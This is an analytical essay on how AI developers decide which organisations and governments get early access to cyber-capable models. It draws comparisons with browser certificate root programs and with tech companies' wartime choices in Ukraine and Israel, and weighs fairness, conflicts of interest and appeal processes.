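Ee and Kraprayoon had worked out such a view before Glasswing existed. Their May 2025 report introduced the term "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026).

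In the 2025 method, the developer first assesses how much the model's capabilities could help defenders and how much harm they could do in the wrong hands. It then sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source code. Next, it rates possible defenders on how much other people depend on them and how well they could use the model without losing control of it. Finally, it decides how tightly to restrict access. It can promote wide access to a low-risk model, manage access to a riskier one, or deny the most dangerous to all but a few. Defenders usually have to be more capable to get access to a stronger model.

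"Keystone defenders", such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, do well on both scales. They are keystones because so much other software and so many other organisations depend on their work. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as a hospital with no security staff, are a harder problem because they matter a great deal but could not supervise a powerful model. "Force multipliers" are less critical themselves but help many others. Under this method, software suppliers, security providers and critical infrastructure might get controlled access to a high-risk model, while small businesses might be left out.

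All three of those keystone examples became Glasswing partners 11 months later. This counts in Anthropic's favour because outside researchers with no customers to please had already picked the same kind of organisation, so the launch list had a rationale beyond business.

However, the method leaves the choice of goal, which is the most contestable step, to the developer. Rating defenders can help a company reach its goal but can't show whether that goal is the right one. The report also described its approach as flexible guidance rather than rigid rules, so it is useful for planning but gives little basis for a complaint.

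By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon were worried that early access alone would do too little. They argued that restricting a model gives defenders time, but that a hospital can't use that time without tools suited to its systems and people to install them. They estimated from past trends that open-weight models lag the best ones by about eight months. They wanted much more effort put into promoting access, in three stages: working out which defenders need help first, turning the models into tools that work in a water plant or a hospital, and sending engineers to help set them up.

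They also proposed two criteria for deciding who gets access first. One is reach, which favours cloud companies and security providers because improving their products benefits many customers at once. The other is how serious the consequences of a failure would be, which favours energy, water, transport and communications, where the harm would be immediate. Glasswing's first group looks much more like a list based on reach, and Ee and Kraprayoon thought it leaned heavily towards large US firms.

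Their proposal gives developers a smaller role than the 2025 method did. AI companies would supply models and computing power, but they lack the "capacity or know-how" to close the gaps in a hospital's defences. Security vendors have little commercial reason to build products for small, scattered customers. So governments would have to organise the effort and pay for much of it. Ee and Kraprayoon point to a US health research programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. They also think society should decide collectively which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict.

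### Customers, investors and competitors

Google's place in Project Glasswing shows how complicated a developer's interests can be. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and competes with them through Gemini. Amazon is also a major investor and resells the models. Microsoft resells them too, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. All four companies were launch partners, and Anthropic's announcement did not mention the investments.

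Anthropic had a financial interest in the success of several organisations it selected. This may have made no difference, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's rented computing and any sensible list of defenders would probably include them. But outsiders have no record of the decision that would show whether it mattered.

Access was clearly valuable by June, when Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies used to get their edge from talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also got it from access to models. Axios noted that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while making money from them, at a time when both were considering going public. It was unsure whether companies with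 access would build products that those without it couldn't match.

Lobbying is a bad way to find the defenders who most need help, because a small water utility may not know whom to call, while a large security company has staff whose job is to talk to suppliers.

Admission can even be newsworthy. When Anthropic accepted the security company ArmorCode into its verification programme in August, the trade press covered it (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Customers comparing security products may well take the developer's approval as a sign of quality.

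There is little evidence about who lost out, and Axios did not name any organisation that had tried and failed to get in. Delays are easier to see, since power, water and health care organisations mostly joined two months after the technology companies. Anthropic didn't name the June members, but sources told CyberScoop that they included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, which manages and protects data. Netskope competes with Palo Alto Networks, which had been in the programme since April. Two months is a long time to be without a tool that a rival is using, although nothing public shows that Netskope asked for access earlier.

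The conflict is sharpest where developers sell their own security products. Anthropic has Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches, and OpenAI calls Daybreak a "cybersecurity product suite". Suppose a start-up wants to build a better code scanner on one of Anthropic's less restricted models. Admission to the programme covers only work on the start-up's own systems. To serve customers, it must apply separately for each product, explaining what the product does and how customers will use it. Anthropic then decides whether its potential competitor may go ahead. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

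OpenAI likewise bars ordinary Daybreak members from building their access into products for customers. According to OpenAI's partner page, security companies that want to do this go through a separate partner programme, whose members include Akamai.

These rules make sense for security, because vetting the start-up would achieve little if every customer could then use the model to write exploits. But a developer can also use the rules to slow down a competitor, and an applicant whose product is stuck in review can't tell whether the delay is for security or to limit competition.

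### Refusal and removal

Anthropic emails rejected applicants its decision, but the programme's terms include no commitment to give reasons and no appeal process. Applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. This lets someone who uploaded the wrong certificate fix the mistake quickly, but it is little use to applicants who don't know what the problem was.

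An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, listed five factors likely to affect the company's decisions. They included whether Anthropic could confirm what an applicant organisation does, whether the laws it operates under might force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, which called for "a more cautious approach". The current version no longer has this list.

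OpenAI is more explicit about how little it will explain. It warns that if an individual fails verification, its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or "provide details about the checks behind the result". The applicant may get another attempt, but this isn't guaranteed. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, and people outside the supported regions can't get approval, whatever their work.

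Removal works similarly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When OpenAI removes people over account security or a change of plan, it does tell them which requirement they no longer meet. They can fix the problem and reapply, but approval is again not guaranteed.

Members can lose access even if they have done nothing wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. The company apologised and accepted that the error was its own. A bank that closed accounts by mistake would normally reopen them, but OpenAI required those people to apply again under its current rules, with no promise that they would get their access back.

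Both companies have improved on publicity, one of Daniels and Sabin's standards for rationing health care, since applicants can now read many of the criteria. They do badly on another standard, appeals, because reapplying sends the case back to the same company and the applicant may not know what to argue.

### What the developers say in reply

Both companies describe restricted access as temporary. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and that it wants to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once it has strong enough safeguards. Some people outside the programme found the restriction reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison wrote "I can live with that" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, because he thought the risks were credible and trusted teams needed the extra time.

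AI developers have also put money into widening access. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, mainly for open-source developers, and extended Mythos 5's security capabilities to more defenders through its security partners, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. These measures help with the complaint that too few organisations get access, but they do less about conflicts of interest, since the AI company also chooses who receives the credits, and credits bring in future customers.

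OpenAI answers the charge of favouritism by calling for objective criteria, but only some of its current criteria are objective. OpenAI can check whether a security key meets the standard, but someone there has to judge how much an applicant would "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which Cisco can show more easily than a county hospital can.

Anthropic has gone further in admitting the limits of its position. When it launched Glasswing, it wrote that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone" and suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and the public sector might be the ideal home for such projects in the medium term. It did not say that this body should choose who gets the models. When Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, it brought the US government into reviews for the highest tier and kept the decisions on the other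 two for itself.

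## Browser root programs: private gatekeepers with published rules

Like AI developers, browser makers decide whom other people's computers should trust, without a vote or a law behind them. They have done so since September 1995, when Netscape shipped a browser with a built-in list of organisations that could vouch for websites. No private gatekeeping in digital security has run for longer, and browser makers have removed enough organisations from their lists to show how they use this power.

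### How the trusted list works

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank's computer and not one run by someone who has taken over the wifi. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. But anyone can set up as a CA, so the browser traces the signature back to a root certificate, usually through an intermediate key that the CA uses for everyday signing. If the root is on the browser maker's list of trusted roots, the page opens; otherwise, the customer gets a warning.

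A browser or operating-system maker uses a root program to decide which CAs go on its trusted list. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, puts four root programs at the top of the system, run by Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google. About 200 major CAs depend on these four programs' decisions, and many versions of Linux copy Mozilla's list. A CA on the list can generally vouch for any site in the world, so one careless company can endanger people who have never heard of it.

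Governments once expected to do this job. A 1995 Utah law made a state agency the root authority, and several other US states and Malaysia passed laws modelled on it. Mueller describes how online commerce moved faster than governments did. Commercial CAs found that they could sell certificates without special legislation, and Netscape had to ship its browser with some list of trusted CAs. Nobody authorised browser makers to police CAs, but like AI developers, they got the power by making the product in which the decision takes effect.

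### Getting onto the list

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, decides whether to admit CAs through a public process and charges them nothing to join. An applicant files its request in a database that several root programs share. It must publish its practices, show that an auditor watched it create its root key, and supply independent audits covering the whole period since then. Other CAs and outside researchers can question the applicant on a public mailing list. The audits continue every year after admission, and Mozilla changes its policy only after public consultation.

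Mozilla still has a lot of discretion. Its policy puts it "under no obligation to explain the reasoning behind any inclusion decision" and lets it remove a CA "at its sole discretion", the same phrase Anthropic uses about its cyber programme. A CA that objects can appeal, but only to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. In practice the discretion is narrower than it sounds, because the evidence is public. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* also gives guidance on when to refuse or remove a CA, and Mozilla promises to announce when it removes a CA for breaking its rules.

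Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) instead requires that a CA's value to Chrome users exceed the risk of trusting it. Google measures value mainly by how widely people use the CA's certificates, which favours large CAs. To help Google judge the risk, CAs must report all their failures on a public bug tracker, even those they consider minor. The policy does not describe an appeal process.

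Outsiders can check much of this record through certificate transparency, which Google employees proposed in 2013. CAs enter their certificates in searchable public logs that can't be edited without detection. A bank, for example, can look for certificates in its own name that it never requested. Since June 2026 Google has required CAs to log each certificate before issuing it.

The CA/Browser Forum sets the shared technical rules. Its *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status. According to an attendee interviewed for *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024), the ostensible purpose of its first meeting in 2005 was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs", the cheap certificates that were undercutting the established CAs. The Forum became a serious rule-maker only after a disaster in 2011.

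A Forum ballot needs a majority of the browser makers and two thirds of the CAs that vote to pass. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because only 35% of the CAs did. Apple imposed the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote. The CAs are supposed to represent website owners, and the browser makers are supposed to represent users. This probably works better for users, because a browser maker loses them if its product is unsafe or blocks too many sites.

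### Getting thrown off it

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. The main aim was to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran, according to *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller, 2023). DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after an Iranian user asked Google about a strange browser warning. The major browser makers withdrew trust within days of each other, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month. The Iranians whose mail the intruder may have read had no contract with DigiNotar and no practical way to hold it to account.

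Symantec was a harder target because it was the largest CA, with more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google found that Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google eventually claimed that Symantec's CAs had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127. Google also objected that Symantec had let at least four other parties issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. After demanding improvements for 18 months, Google published a removal plan in July 2017.

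Dropping Symantec all at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Chrome stopped accepting its certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

Mozilla acted against TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, although nobody had shown that it had issued a false certificate. In November 2022 Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary told Mozilla's mailing list that he and Serge Egelman of Berkeley had found that TrustCor shared officers with another company. That company had paid app developers to include code that harvested data from people's phones. A TrustCor executive answered questions on the list and denied wrongdoing. On 30 November Mozilla concluded that the concerns were substantiated and that the risks of keeping TrustCor outweighed the benefits. It stopped trusting TrustCor certificates issued after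 that day.

Of these cases, TrustCor's is the most like vetting a cyber defender, because the question was who stood behind the company rather than what it had done. The evidence was circumstantial and might not have satisfied a court. But TrustCor saw the evidence, answered it in public and got a decision with reasons in about three weeks.

Google's case against Entrust rested on the company's whole record. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced the decision on 27 June. Tsai's *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes the grounds, which were six years of "compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and no measurable progress after public incident reports. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the events had "no security implications".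 In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) also wrote "We understand what led us here." These statements are compatible, because Google did not need to show that anyone had suffered an attack. It needed to show only that a company that repeatedly broke small promises was unlikely to keep large ones.

Chrome continued to trust Entrust certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired. Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November. These dates come from a page where DigiCert invites Entrust's customers to switch.

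In May 2025 Google announced that it would stop trusting certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The Stack's *Untrusted Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese Hungarian CAs* quotes Google's reasons, which repeat the Entrust notice almost word for word. That wording explains little by itself, but the CAs' incident reports were already public. CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates* reports that Apple had already dropped one Netlock root in November 2024, so Google was not alone in doubting Netlock.

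The system's latest failure came to light in October 2026, when the private keys of eight intermediate certificates at eMudhra, an Indian CA, turned out to be very easy to guess. Helme (2026) recovered the keys himself, as he describes in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, and one was the number 4. Anyone who guessed them could have impersonated any website. The site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) dates the certificates to April 2025, so neither the yearly audits nor the root programs had caught the mistake in 18 months.

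The logs were more useful than the audits. They contained no certificates from these intermediates, which indicates that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging, though plenty of other software doesn't require it. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day the root programs received the report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. eMudhra is now leaving the global market for website certificates, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026).

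### Recourse, and what the strictness achieved

A CA facing removal can argue its case in public and try to reform. But no independent body can overturn a browser maker's decision, and a CA that loses rarely recovers. By April 2026, Mozilla was listing two of Entrust's roots under Sectigo, another competitor.

Website owners fare worse in one respect, because they have to replace their certificates despite having done nothing wrong. Google told customers of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock to move to another CA as soon as reasonably possible. Website owners face similar work when a browser maker changes its technical rules. *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites that depend on a type of CA key it is phasing out. But replacements are easy to find, and some are free. Companies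 can also override a browser maker's decision by installing the rejected root on their own machines, according to CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome*.

Root programs do well on publicity but badly on appeals, by the standards that Daniels and Sabin set for rationing health care. Their best defence is probably the fall in faulty certificates. Grindal and colleagues cite a study which found that more than 12% of the certificates issued in 2012 contained errors or broke the rules, against 0.02% in 2017. Strict gatekeeping can't explain all of the improvement. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that opened in 2015, issues certificates automatically, which avoids errors such as mistyped company names.

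### Whose interests the gatekeepers serve

Grindal and colleagues are too generous when they argue that browser makers can be trusted with this power because they "do not participate in the CA market" and gain nothing from unfair exclusions. The same study names Google Trust Services among the CAs that other companies rely on, and Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists both Google and Amazon as owners of roots. Two Mozilla employees helped found Let's Encrypt, and both Mozilla and Google have sponsored it. In a sample of nearly 500,000 websites from January 2023, Let's Encrypt had issued 61% of the certificates. When Google removes a CA, some of that CA's customers may well move to Google or to a CA that Google helps fund.

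There is no good evidence that this has decided a case. Let's Encrypt charges nothing, and Apple and Mozilla reached the same decision on Entrust as Google. Google's own CA also needs approval from Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft to be of much use. OpenAI needs no comparable approval when it decides which security companies get its strongest model.

The national bias is harder to answer. All four leading programs belong to American organisations, and US-headquartered firms have supplied about 60% of the participants in the CA/Browser Forum. China insists on national control of the internet more than almost any other country, yet when Mueller checked a sample of Chinese websites in late 2025, foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued most of the certificates. Microsoft does admit several government CAs that Apple and Mozilla don't, including Dutch, Saudi and Thai ones. But website owners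 want certificates that work in every browser, so admission by Microsoft alone doesn't help a CA much.

### Europe's reply

The European Union has tried to regain some control over which CAs browsers trust. Its revised eIDAS regulation, a law on electronic identity that took effect in May 2024, covers "qualified" website certificates, which state who legally owns a site and can be issued only by CAs that a national supervisor has approved. Article 45 obliges browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity, and it rules out mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. European governments already supervise these CAs, so there is a clear political case against giving a company in California the final say on whether a Hungarian CA can vouch for a Hungarian website.

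More than 500 security researchers eventually signed an open letter against the near-final text in November 2023. They objected that any member state could approve a CA that browser makers could not remove, and that this CA could vouch for any site in any country. A government that controlled such a CA could read anyone's encrypted traffic, including that of its own citizens. The researchers also feared that the ban on extra requirements would stop browser makers from insisting on safeguards such as transparency logs.

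The worry was plausible, since Kazakhstan's government has forced people to install a root certificate that let it spy on their communications. State approval had also failed within the EU. DigiNotar was on the Dutch regulator's register of qualified providers, and the regulator removed it about two weeks after the browser makers had acted.

The final law partly addressed the critics' objections. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, says that the duty to recognise these certificates should not affect browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they think best. Article 45a lets a browser maker with "substantiated concerns" about a security breach take precautions against a certificate. It must then explain why in writing to the European Commission, the national supervisor and the CA. The supervisor investigates and either withdraws the certificate's qualified status or asks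 the browser maker to lift the precautions.

Whatever its effect on web security, this procedure adds a reviewer from outside the company who hears both sides, which root programs otherwise lack. It also lets the company act first and defend its decision afterwards, which an AI developer would need if it suspected a member of misusing a model. The risk is that the reviewer, a national supervisor, may be reluctant to rule against a CA that its own government wants to keep.

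### What carries over to AI models

The most useful lesson for AI developers is that an open process can be fast. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's certificates on the day of the report, and the TrustCor dispute took about three weeks from accusation to decision. Root programs also show that a private company can hold much of the argument in public and still control the result.

Having several gatekeepers also helps with AI access, because a defender refused by one developer can try another. A CA, by contrast, needs every major browser maker to accept it, so one refusal can ruin it. Root programs, however, watch the same public evidence and can notice when one of them is too lax or too harsh. AI developers can't check each other this way because they don't see each other's applications.

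The comparison starts to fail because outsiders have less evidence to check. A false certificate works only if someone presents it to a victim's browser, and browsers that enforce logging will reject it unless it is in a public log. An outsider can therefore catch a CA's mistake, as an Iranian Gmail user did even before the logs existed. Someone who misuses a model to find a flaw leaves traces mainly in the developer's records, which are full of customers' secrets. If OpenAI removes a penetration tester for suspicious activity, nobody outside the company can check whether the suspicion was reasonable. Outside auditors could inspect the records in confidence, but the eMudhra case is a warning against relying on audits alone.

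Root programs also do not have to ration places, because admitting one CA takes nothing away from the next. Google limits each owner to two roots but does not limit the number of owners. With early access, someone has to decide who goes first. Mozilla's policy would be a good template for checking whether a water company can be trusted with a powerful model, but it would not help a developer decide whether the water company should get access before a browser maker, because Mozilla has never had to rank the CAs that qualify.

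## When companies choose which states to defend

Some applicants for early access are governments, so a company in one country helps decide how well another country can defend itself. American technology companies have made similar choices in wartime since 2022. They have helped Ukraine but also limited what it could do with their services, and in another conflict they withdrew some services from an army.

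### Microsoft and the volunteers in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, a few hours before Russia's missile attack began, Microsoft's researchers detected new data-destroying software in Ukrainian networks. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote four days later that Microsoft had warned the Ukrainian government and updated its antivirus service within three hours. He acknowledged that Microsoft was not a government or a country, but said that defending governments from cyberattacks was one of its main responsibilities.

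Microsoft also helped Ukraine move government data out of reach of missiles. Ukrainian law had barred state bodies from storing data in public clouds until parliament relaxed the rule shortly before the invasion. Ministries then copied their data to Microsoft's and other companies' data centres abroad. By November 2022, Microsoft put its total support at more than $400 million and had promised free services through 2023.

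Nobody seriously disputes that Microsoft gave this help, but much of the evidence for its effect comes from Microsoft. Its June 2022 report, *Defending Ukraine*, credited advances in threat detection and in protecting individual computers with helping Ukraine withstand most attacks. Microsoft sells products that do both. CyberScoop reported that outside researchers found too little technical evidence in the report to check some of its claims. Ukraine also had years of experience of Russian cyberattacks, including two on its power grid, and help from the US military.

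Other security companies and experts worked through the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a volunteer group that Greg Rattray, a former White House official, organised soon after the invasion. Ukrainian agencies told the group what they needed, and it looked for members who could provide threat intelligence, software licences or training. This gave Ukraine more say over priorities than if each company had offered what it wanted to give. But Ukraine could not make the volunteers continue if they lost interest.

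### Starlink's limits

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best-known example of a company restricting a service that a country at war depends on, though it isn't a cyber defence tool. SpaceX switched Starlink on in Ukraine hours after the Ukrainian digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly appealed to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

SpaceX has confirmed some of the limits it set. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. Musk has also acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, but he later corrected this. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that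 Musk had shut down coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A new dispute began on 14 October 2026, when Ukrainian soldiers reported restrictions on Starshield, Starlink's military version. Butenko, Yeung and colleagues reported in *Ukraine says SpaceX restricted Starlink services, disrupting military operations* (2026) that Ukrainian authorities said they had not expected the restrictions. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) collected the explanations. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. An anonymous White House source said the administration had nothing to do with it. US senator Thom Tillis said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

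Ten days later Musk said that SpaceX had in fact throttled ordinary Starlink, because Ukraine's military had broken the terms of service by using it for offensive drone strikes. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he still held the government responsible for any changes to Starshield, and that the restrictions had disrupted front-line operations for more than a week. Ukrainian officials disputed that their forces had broken the terms, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

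SpaceX has admitted throttling Starlink, but nobody has admitted limiting Starshield. For more than a week, Ukraine could not be sure whether it had to persuade a company or a president. An inspector general can examine what the Pentagon did, but has much less power over a decision SpaceX made alone. Tucker's *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (2026) quotes a complaint from US allies, who are also customers: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

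### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

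Microsoft did not confirm everything in the articles. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's data, so it did not establish what the recordings contained or how the army had used them.

Microsoft also said that the decision would not affect its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. The company had stopped one use of its technology without making the country's networks less safe. This would be harder with a dual-use cyber model. A developer could still admit a country's health ministry and refuse its military intelligence service, but it would need a way to check that the ministry did not share its access.

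### Should a company have this choice?

Ukraine's experience supports letting companies use their discretion in an emergency. Microsoft could see the attack because it already protected computers in Ukraine, and it could respond in three hours because it didn't need a treaty or a vote. Few governments could have supplied a satellite network or spare data centres as quickly. Discretion also lets a company refuse to serve an aggressor. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, which it couldn't have done if it had a duty to treat all governments alike.

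However, companies with this freedom can make foreign policy without authorisation. Musk's refusal helped decide whether Ukraine would attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, which was a question about the risk of a wider war. American voters can remove a president who makes such a choice badly, but they can't remove Musk, and Ukrainians can't vote out either of them.

A company may also withdraw help whenever it likes. Buyers accept this for most products, but a country that has built its drone operations around one network can't replace it during a battle. Cyber models are easier to replace when several developers offer similar ones, although a security agency would still have to rebuild its tools and pass another company's vetting.

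The third problem is that private help tends to go to countries that companies already care about. Ukraine had the sympathy of most Western governments and a minister who could get Musk's attention with a single post. A poorer country facing a similar attack might have neither, and no company would have to explain why it didn't help.

International law does little to correct this. The Hague Conventions of 1907 place the duties of neutrality mainly on states. A neutral state need not stop its companies from selling weapons to one side, or from letting that side use their telegraph and telephone lines. If it restricts either, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides. On that reading, Microsoft could help Ukraine and refuse Russia without breaking the law of neutrality. Many lawyers also argue that states may favour the victim of an unlawful attack.

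The International Committee of the Red Cross is more concerned about the danger to the companies. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Fixing a hospital's software would not normally count as taking part, but helping an army guide its drones could. A data centre can also become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military operations. The Red Cross has urged technology companies to recognise these risks and, where they can, to separate the services they give armed forces from those that civilians use.

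### Which governments got the models in 2026

The US government got access to Mythos Preview first. Before announcing the model in April, Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials, and the NSA received access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

Britain was the first foreign country to get access. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already examined one of Anthropic's models before release. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, and contrasted the institute's "proven track record" with the EU's untested AI Office. A testing record is a good reason to choose who evaluates a model, but a weaker reason to choose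 which country's hospitals get help. But Britain did use such models for defense. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that government departments had found more than 400 flaws while testing frontier models.

OpenAI instead began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in late April to vet them and sign them up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Although government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, OpenAI still chose whom to brief first.

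The EU had to wait much longer for Mythos. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the European Commission had spent weeks asking for access and had met Anthropic four or five times. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said the EU must have access "on equal terms" and could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington chose which models it saw. Her colleague Sandro Gozi said Europe could not depend on private companies, or on decisions made elsewhere, to understand its weaknesses.

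OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission's AI Office, European businesses and governments. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". But the offer also suited OpenAI commercially. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU was unsure whether it would get access elsewhere.

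Not every authority wanted faster access. According to CCStartup, the Swiss financial regulator warned in April that giving banks immediate, broad access to Mythos could be a systemic risk, because the model's findings might overwhelm their security teams. The regulator worried about the same shortage of staff that makes a small hospital a difficult candidate for early access.

Japan's access seems to have come through diplomacy. The news site PixelMind AI reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's visit to Tokyo ended with a promise of access, which Japanese finance minister Satsuki Katayama then disclosed. This account needs better confirmation.

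On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners that included the US government. Anthropic didn't publish the list of countries, but the *Financial Times* named 14, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026). Eight were European (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others were Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also reported as new members. A country's place on the list doesn't mean that its government could use the model. The South Korean members that Business Today names, for example, are all companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom).

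Ten days later, a US export-control order led Anthropic to cut off everyone's access. British officials asked for an exemption and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA had started using Mythos by then, since the same article describes it both as recently in talks and as one of the bodies that lost access.

The administration lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, a Commission spokesman said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" talks on getting Mythos, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, more than three months had passed since Anthropic told the Commission that the agency could join.

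By November OpenAI was supplying its models to a wide group of European agencies. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, lists NATO's communications agency, ENISA, France's ANSSI, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry, which uses the models to defend civilian infrastructure. The Polish response team CERT Polska used the models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, so countries without access to the models can also benefit by installing them.

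EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) describes a joint review of 27 software projects by ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The agencies used models from several developers, so the result is evidence that they can use such models well, but not that OpenAI's was the best choice.

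### Approval, alliance or need?

US approval best explains when Anthropic admitted foreign governments. Quartz (2026) cites reports that the company required US clearance first and that Washington had blocked at least some earlier attempts to expand the programme. The EU was offered access only after weeks of talks with the US government. The June order then cut off countries that Anthropic had already accepted, and Axios reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

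US government approval explains OpenAI's choices less well. OpenAI offered its cyber model to the EU in May, while the government was opposing wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. The models were different, so the government may have considered OpenAI's less dangerous. But the two companies also had very different relations with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A European agency's access to a model could therefore depend on a dispute between an American company and its government.

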